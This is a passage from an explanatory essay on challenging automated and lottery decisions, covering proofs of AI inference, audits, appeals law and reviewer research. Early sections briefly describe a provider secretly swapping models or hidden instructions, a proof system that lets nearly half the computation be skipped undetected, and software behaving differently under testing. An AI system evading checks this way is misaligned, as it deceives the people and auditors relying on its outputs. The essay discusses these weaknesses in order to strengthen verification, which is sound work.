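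An employer that ranks applicants with another company's language model can't see what that company runs. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the company could quietly substitute a smaller model to save money, or change the hidden instructions that come before the employer's question. The employer can't check the answer by recalculating it if the company keeps its model secret.

Researchers have made proofs for these models much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needs 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable* (November 2026), Solberg proved a run of 4,096 tokens, or pieces of words, through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the proof costs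 only 6.4 cents. An employer that used one such run for each of 1,000 applicants would pay $64 for the proofs, which is little compared with the cost of hiring someone.

The proofs' limitations are now as much of an obstacle as their price. Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would reveal a model that a company wanted to keep secret. They also require a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers. On a standard text, that version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86 percent of the time. Such small differences could change the order of two similar applicants, so the employer would have to use and test the whole-number version from the start.

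Solberg describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the model and works on one with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers a single token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. That might be enough for a yes-or-no answer but not for a written assessment.

Song's system leaves the company's normal software unchanged and checks a random sample of its calculations. At the default settings, a company could skip or alter just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Tightening the limit from a half to a tenth makes the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song designed the system to catch companies that cut costs, and it is not guaranteed to detect small changes to the output. Such changes matter more in a hiring decision than in a chat, because one altered word could turn a yes into a no.

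Companies do not yet widely sell zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 review, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and judged that the method still needed research and development for the largest models. Industry usually relies on trusted hardware instead, as *ZK-SR117* explains. A bank, for example, runs its calculations in a sealed part of a chip, and the chip certifies which program ran. This is cheaper, but the examiner has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the bank.

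### What outside audits add

Auditors can check what a proof leaves out, such as whether a rule is lawful and the data are accurate. But they often have to test software from the outside, by feeding it cases and looking at the results. Kroll and colleagues consider this the weakest way to study a program, because no set of test cases covers every applicant. A program can also behave differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests.

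Audits can also come too late or cover the wrong version of a program. In May 2011, the month of the visa failure, the State Department's inspectors reported that the office responsible was neglecting the department's own standards for managing technology, but the faulty program had already picked its winners. Kroll and colleagues report that American election officials have often run voting machines on updated software that nobody had certified, instead of the version that had passed inspection.

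Proofs could help most here, since an auditor could publish the fingerprint of the version it examined and the institution could prove that this version made each later decision. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a language model's calculations layer by layer, already compares the fingerprint of the model in use with the one announced. Solberg expects auditors to be among the first users of Sable, partly because each proof for a 4,096-token request is about 135 megabytes and takes a computer about 19 seconds to check. A rejected applicant is unlikely to check one herself, and even a perfect proof would not show her which fact about her had counted against her.

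## What should a person be able to challenge?

Suppose a bank turns down an applicant and proves that it applied its announced rule. The proof doesn't help her if she thinks the rule overlooked something about her. She needs someone who will listen and can change the result. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied submissions from people and organizations on the Australian government's proposed AI ethics principles, which included contestability. The respondents disagreed about what the word meant, but the processes they described resembled existing appeals against human decisions. Some of those appeals involved lotteries, where officials had to work out what a person could still challenge when the choice was random.

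A person who loses can object to four things:

| Objection | Against a lottery | Against a model |
|---|---|---|
| I should not have been in this pool, or I should have been | Yes: a board calls up a man it should have deferred | Yes: a hospital wrongly leaves a patient off the waiting list |
| The rule is wrong | Yes: the draft takes only men | Yes: the liver score counts only five years |
| The rule was not applied as announced | Yes: nobody stirred the capsules in 1969 | Yes: an update accidentally changes the liver ranking |
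| The result is wrong for me | Hardly: the draw made no claim about anyone | Yes: the software has a fact wrong, or the case is unusual |

A man with a low draft number who says his family will go hungry if he leaves is objecting to the pool, because he thinks the state should have left men like him out of it. Institutions that use lotteries mostly consider personal circumstances before or after the draw. A model uses them to make the selection, so a mistake about them can affect the result.

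### Appeals against the draft board

A low lottery number put a man at risk only if his local board had classified him as available for service. The board could defer him as a student or because his family depended on him, and it could exempt him as unfit. It could also accept him as a conscientious objector, who normally owed two years of civilian work instead. Much of the legal argument about the draft was over these classifications.

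A man who disagreed with his classification could ask to appear before the board, though not with a lawyer, and could then appeal to a state board. If the state board split, he could appeal to a national one. Officials could not order him to report for service while an appeal was open.

Getting to court was much harder. Under a 1967 law, a registrant generally had to wait for the order to report. He could then refuse it and raise his complaint as a defense at his criminal trial, risking five years in prison, or join the army and ask a judge to release him. Even then, the judge would overturn a classification only if it had no basis in fact.

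Conscientious objectors showed the limits of this system, because some objected to the rule itself rather than to how a board had applied it. Congress exempted men whose religious training and belief made them oppose all war. In 1970 the Supreme Court extended this to men with equally strong moral convictions, but in 1971 it refused to extend it to men who objected only to particular wars, as many did to Vietnam. A local board that agreed with those men still could not have exempted them, because it had no power to change the rule.

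The boxer Muhammad Ali lost his claim to be a conscientious objector before the lottery existed, and he refused to join the army in 1967. The Justice Department had advised the appeal board that he failed all three tests: he did not oppose every war, his objection was not religious, and he was not sincere. The government conceded before the Supreme Court that it had been wrong about the last two. The appeal board had given no reason for its decision, so nobody could tell whether it had relied on the remaining ground, and the Court overturned his conviction in 1971. Three months later, Congress gave registered men the right to a brief written statement of a board's reasons if they asked for one.

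The draft therefore gave men a reasonably full set of appeals over whether they belonged in the pool, and almost no way to challenge the draw itself. Men with December birthdays could argue with their boards about their health or their studies, but the boards couldn't do anything about how the capsules were drawn.

### Appeals against a refused school place

English parents can challenge the rules more easily. When a school has more applicants than places, it allocates them by published criteria such as distance, siblings or a random draw, and parents can object to those criteria before anyone applies. Objections go to the schools adjudicator, the official who approved Brighton's lottery. They must arrive by 15 May of the year before the rules take effect, more than five months before applications for secondary school close.

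A parent whose child then misses out can appeal to an independent panel. England's *School Admission Appeals Code 2022* sets out two stages:

1. The panel asks whether the school's rules were lawful and whether the school applied them correctly and impartially. If a mistake cost the child a place, the parent normally wins. The panel also asks whether taking another child would harm the school, and if it would not, the parent wins too.
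2. If the school made no decisive mistake and is full, the panel weighs the harm of one more pupil against the family's reasons for wanting this school, including what it offers that others don't.

In its second stage, the panel hears parents' reasons why their child in particular should have a place, which a lottery hardly takes into account. A boy who lost a fair draw may still get in because only this school teaches the language he has been learning. The draw decides between children the admission authority knows little about, and the panel then looks closely at the few whose parents say they have a special reason.

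A letter refusing a place has to give the reason for the refusal and the deadline for appealing. Parents get ten school days' notice of the hearing, which generally has to take place within 40 school days of the appeal deadline. The panel should normally write to them within five school days of the hearing, in a letter that must be "easily comprehensible". Nobody who has a stake in the result or took part in the original decision may sit on the panel. If the panel decides that the child should be admitted, the school has to admit them.

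Most parents who appeal still lose. The Department for Education's *Admission appeals in England* (2026) reports that panels heard 34,711 appeals for the school year beginning in September 2025 and upheld 6,414, or 18.5 percent. That is about one success for every 230 new pupils. The success rate for secondary schools has fallen from 26.3 percent in 2016 to 19.5 percent, and it varies from 8.3 percent in London to 32.7 percent in the North East, perhaps because it is harder to fit another child into a London school. These figures do not separate parents who exposed a mistake from those who persuaded a panel that their child was a special case, and they cover every kind of admission rule, not only lotteries.

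Appeals over places in infant classes, for children up to about seven, have their own test because the law limits these classes to 30 pupils per teacher. The panel can't weigh the family's reasons unless the school made a mistake or its refusal was so unreasonable that no sensible authority would have made it. Only 8.1 percent of these appeals succeeded, against 26.4 percent for older primary classes. The narrower test probably explains some of that gap. If so, what a panel can consider matters at least as much as whether parents get a hearing.

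### The law on automated decisions in December 2026

The main European law on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision.

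The word "alone" weakens Article 22, because a company might avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made this harder and clarified what people can learn about automated decisions.

In the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023, a lender refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but called the weights a trade secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied a number. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

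In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a ten-euro-a-month contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the credit agency had to explain, in a way the customer could understand, how it had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of this is a trade secret, it has to show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides what the customer may see.

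Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Governments mostly agreed, and an explanatory note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) sets out the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. It would also make the exception for contracts easier to use. For example, a bank could let software decide on a loan even if a loan officer could have made the decision.

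The amendment is not yet law. The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations have to wait for the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Parliament should have its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A joint draft from two of its committees also largely preserves the existing safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

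The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the software does not act alone. When an organization uses a system that the Act classes as high-risk in a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in it and of the main elements of the decision. An amendment that Digital Policy Alert records as in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed most duties for high-risk systems. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists education and employment among the affected areas. Rules for these areas now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation is in another part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little force until the rules that define them apply.

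Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make most significant decisions by software without fitting one of the EU's exceptions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The company has to tell the person about the decision and let her respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These rules cover only decisions made without "meaningful human involvement".

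| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, EU | Software decides alone, or a score largely settles the matter | A human, a say and a challenge | In force; amendment pending |
| AI Act, EU | A high-risk system contributed to the decision | An explanation | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act, UK | No meaningful human involvement | Information, a say, a human and a challenge | In force |

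These rights mainly help people who think the result is wrong in their own case, and offer much less to people who think the rule is wrong. A patient of 30 could ask for an explanation of the liver score, and a doctor could confirm that the software had calculated it correctly, but neither would make the score count more than five years. English parents can take a complaint about the rule to an adjudicator and a complaint about their own child's result to a panel. People who object to the rule a model uses to rank them usually have to find grounds for a discrimination claim, or turn to a journalist or a member of parliament.

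### What an appeal needs

*The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, argues that Americans should have an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules that companies must follow before using the software. Kaminski and Urban classify such rights by whether the law sets precise rules or a loose standard for challenges, and by whether it offers only a procedure or also something substantive that the person is entitled to. England's school appeals follow fairly precise rules, while Article 22, which asks for "suitable measures", sets a loose standard. A loose standard suits a law that has to cover everything from mortgages to job applications, but it lets each company design its own procedure for challenges.

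A person first has to know that there is something to challenge. Sarah Meredith found out by accident that software was ranking her for a liver transplant. Each decision should therefore come with a notice of the software's role and the deadline for objecting.

Nora also needs reasons she can use. The Court of Justice suggests explaining what would have changed the result, which helps but is incomplete. Suppose a lender tells Nora that it would have accepted her if her debts had been €2,000 lower. If she has no debts, she knows the lender has mixed her up with somebody else. But if it has her debts right and her income wrong, the explanation won't reveal the mistake. A list of the main facts the software used would let her catch both errors. In a competition, the explanation is also less stable, because the score needed to win a place depends on who else applied.

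The reviewer needs the power to change the result and a source of information other than the model. English grammar schools select by an entrance test, and a parent can argue on appeal that a child did badly on the day. Unless the school has already reviewed the case fairly, the appeal panel can uphold the appeal on other evidence, such as school reports, but it may not devise its own test. In appeals over sixth-form entry requirements, panels may only ask whether the school's decision was reasonable, which gives a student much less scope to challenge it.

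Time limits have to bind the institution as well as the person appealing. A child gains little if a panel rules in his favor the following March. When a decision takes something away, suspending it during the appeal may matter more than ruling quickly. Draft boards could not call a man up while his appeal was open, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court required officials to hold a hearing before they stopped welfare payments. Suspension works less well for scarce goods such as school places, because leaving a place empty during an appeal harms whoever would have had it.

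The last requirement is that repeated mistakes lead to a change in the rule. From 2015, Australia's welfare department used software to look for people it had overpaid, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half. The software treated her as having earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and calculated that she owed money.

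From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted each ruling for the person concerned, did not appeal to a higher court, and kept averaging everyone else's income until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. These appeals succeeded for the people who brought them but did not protect anyone else, because no one had to count the department's losses and act on them.

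*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, draws on the research literature to argue that an AI system should be open to human intervention throughout its life. Its framework includes requests for human review, ways for outsiders to examine the system, and quality checks after it is in use. A simple check would be for the institution to stop using the model for one kind of decision if reviewers overturn more than a fixed share of those decisions, until somebody has found the cause. English appeal panels already have a similar duty to report any unlawful admission rule they come across. The Department for Education's *Academies admission appeals complaints review* (2026) uses parents' complaints about the appeals themselves to suggest how schools can avoid the same faults.

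An appeal process can correct a mistake only if someone appeals. The health research group KFF found that in 2023, patients in the private health plans that cover many older Americans appealed about 12 percent of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Nearly 82 percent of those appeals succeeded at least partly. People probably appealed the strongest cases, so the share of all refusals that were mistaken was probably lower, but many patients who never appealed must have had a good case too.

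Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people trying to secure land rights in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. These people met serious obstacles to using the rights they had on paper, and often depended on lawyers or charity workers. An appeal system that relies on complaints will tend to miss mistakes made about people who are less confident about complaining. This is a reason for auditors to check a random sample of decisions too, including those that nobody has challenged.

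### Does a right to appeal make people think a decision is fair?

Research on procedural justice would predict that a hearing makes a decision seem more legitimate, since it gives people a voice. Experiments with automated decisions have had less clear results.

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. When they explained which review was fairest, they mentioned being understood and treated with dignity, but also having the best chance of a favorable result. The last reason fits the finding that few things make a process seem fairer than winning.

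Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave 267 people a story about a loan application. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The participants were split among several versions of the story, so the study could easily have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that people may care more about being able to contest a decision than about knowing that an employee is involved in it.

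*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment in which people faced an algorithm's unfavorable decision about social media content and received different forms of appeal or none. No form of appeal made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control, than having no appeal. The written appeals may explain this. Many disputed the particular decision, but others objected to the goal of policing content, the use of automation or the system's inconsistency, and a form for arguing that a post should stay up has no place for those complaints.

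The loan applicants and the social media users may also have expected different things from an appeal. People have some experience of banks reversing decisions, while the title of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper suggests how little some participants expected from Facebook. If so, an appeal raises perceived legitimacy only where people believe it could succeed, and an institution can't get that benefit just by adding an appeal button.

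### Do human reviewers change anything?

European and British law both rely heavily on a person who can step in, but that person may simply agree with the software. From 2014, Polish job centers used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and the group determined how much help they could get. Clerks could change someone's group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organization, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The clerks had little time, and some worried about what their supervisors would think. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because a ministry, rather than parliament, had decided which data the program used.

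A low rate of changes doesn't prove that the clerks were wrong to agree, since the program might have been right. Better evidence comes from cases where the software is known to have made a mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines an American child protection office where a technical fault had for a time caused the software to show staff some wrongly calculated risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They evidently used other information they had about the family.

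*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments that found no sign that Dutch participants, including 1,345 civil servants, trusted an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had recently made them wary.

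Reviewers often defer to the machine, but how often depends on their time, their information and what happens to them if they disagree. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies then make it easier to use a bad model, because the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch its errors. Courts can check whether human involvement was real. In 2023 a Dutch appeals court found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in shutting some drivers out of its app, so the drivers had the legal rights that apply to automated decisions.

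Reviewers can do more good hearing appeals than approving every decision. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors she sees but also overturns 5 percent of the correct decisions. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 60 errors and creates 45 new ones. If she reviews only the 200 that people appeal, including 70 that are wrong, she corrects 42 errors and creates six or seven, with a fifth of the work. The random sample is still worth having because the other 30 wrong decisions were never appealed.

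### Who gives up the place?

When a good is scarce, somebody has to supply what a successful appellant receives, and laws on automated decisions say almost nothing about who.

The easiest remedy for a successful appeal is to add a place, as English schools do, so that no other child loses one. Child Law Advice lists children who win an appeal, or whom a school turned away through a procedural error, among the exceptions to the infant class limit, so a class of 30 can become a class of 31. If more parents win than the school can take, the panel compares their cases and admits the children with the strongest ones. The system is unfair in one respect, because panels have to ignore the waiting list, and a child far down it can get in ahead of the child at the top whose parents did not appeal.

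When the number of places is fixed, an institution can hold some back for successful appeals. Suppose a college has 1,000 places and expects 200 appeals, each with a 20 percent chance of success. On average 40 will succeed, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7. A reserve of 50 places would be enough in more than 95 percent of years, and unused places could go to the waiting list, but the last 50 applicants would wait longer for an answer. In the first year the college would have to guess the number of appeals and their success rate, and a new model might lead to far more successful appeals than expected.

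A lottery needs a different remedy. Suppose officials wrongly left Lena out of a draw in which 1,200 people competed for 300 places. Giving her a place would be too generous, because everyone else had only a one in four chance. She should get her own draw at those odds, with a place reserved for her if she wins. If the original draw was verifiable, officials could recompute it with her entry included. It would be simpler to publish the list of entries and hear objections to it before holding the draw.

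Rerunning a lottery makes sense when the fault affected everyone's chances, as in the 2011 visa lottery. It would be a poor response to a single mistake, since hundreds of innocent winners would have to risk their places to make up for one person's loss.

Institutions rarely take a place from a winner openly, and with good reason, since the winner did nothing wrong. English admission authorities can withdraw an offer they made in error, but once the child has started school they can do so only for fraud. Displacement also happens without anyone noticing. The draft needed a certain number of men, so whenever a board granted a deferment, someone further down the order of call moved closer to being drafted. He had no part in the hearing, and if he was drafted, he would never learn which deferment had caused it. By granting deferments generously, a board could therefore be unfair to men it never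 saw.

Software rankings make this problem worse, because correcting one person's score can change many people's positions. Houston's school district scored its teachers with a private company's statistical model and used the scores to dismiss some teachers. The teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not promptly correct even a clerical error, since changing one teacher's score could change every other teacher's. In 2017 a federal judge criticized the system's "house-of-cards fragility" and let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

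An institution can reduce the disturbance by correcting the data before it ranks anyone. It could send each applicant the facts it holds about her, give her two weeks to dispute them, and then run the model. This would correct the wrong birthday, the missing school grades and the record that says an amputee has no foot problems, without taking a place away from anyone else. It would not catch a bad rule or an unusual case. Doctors can't keep donor livers in reserve, and a successful appeal can only affect the next organ, so for livers this may be the only correction that comes in time.
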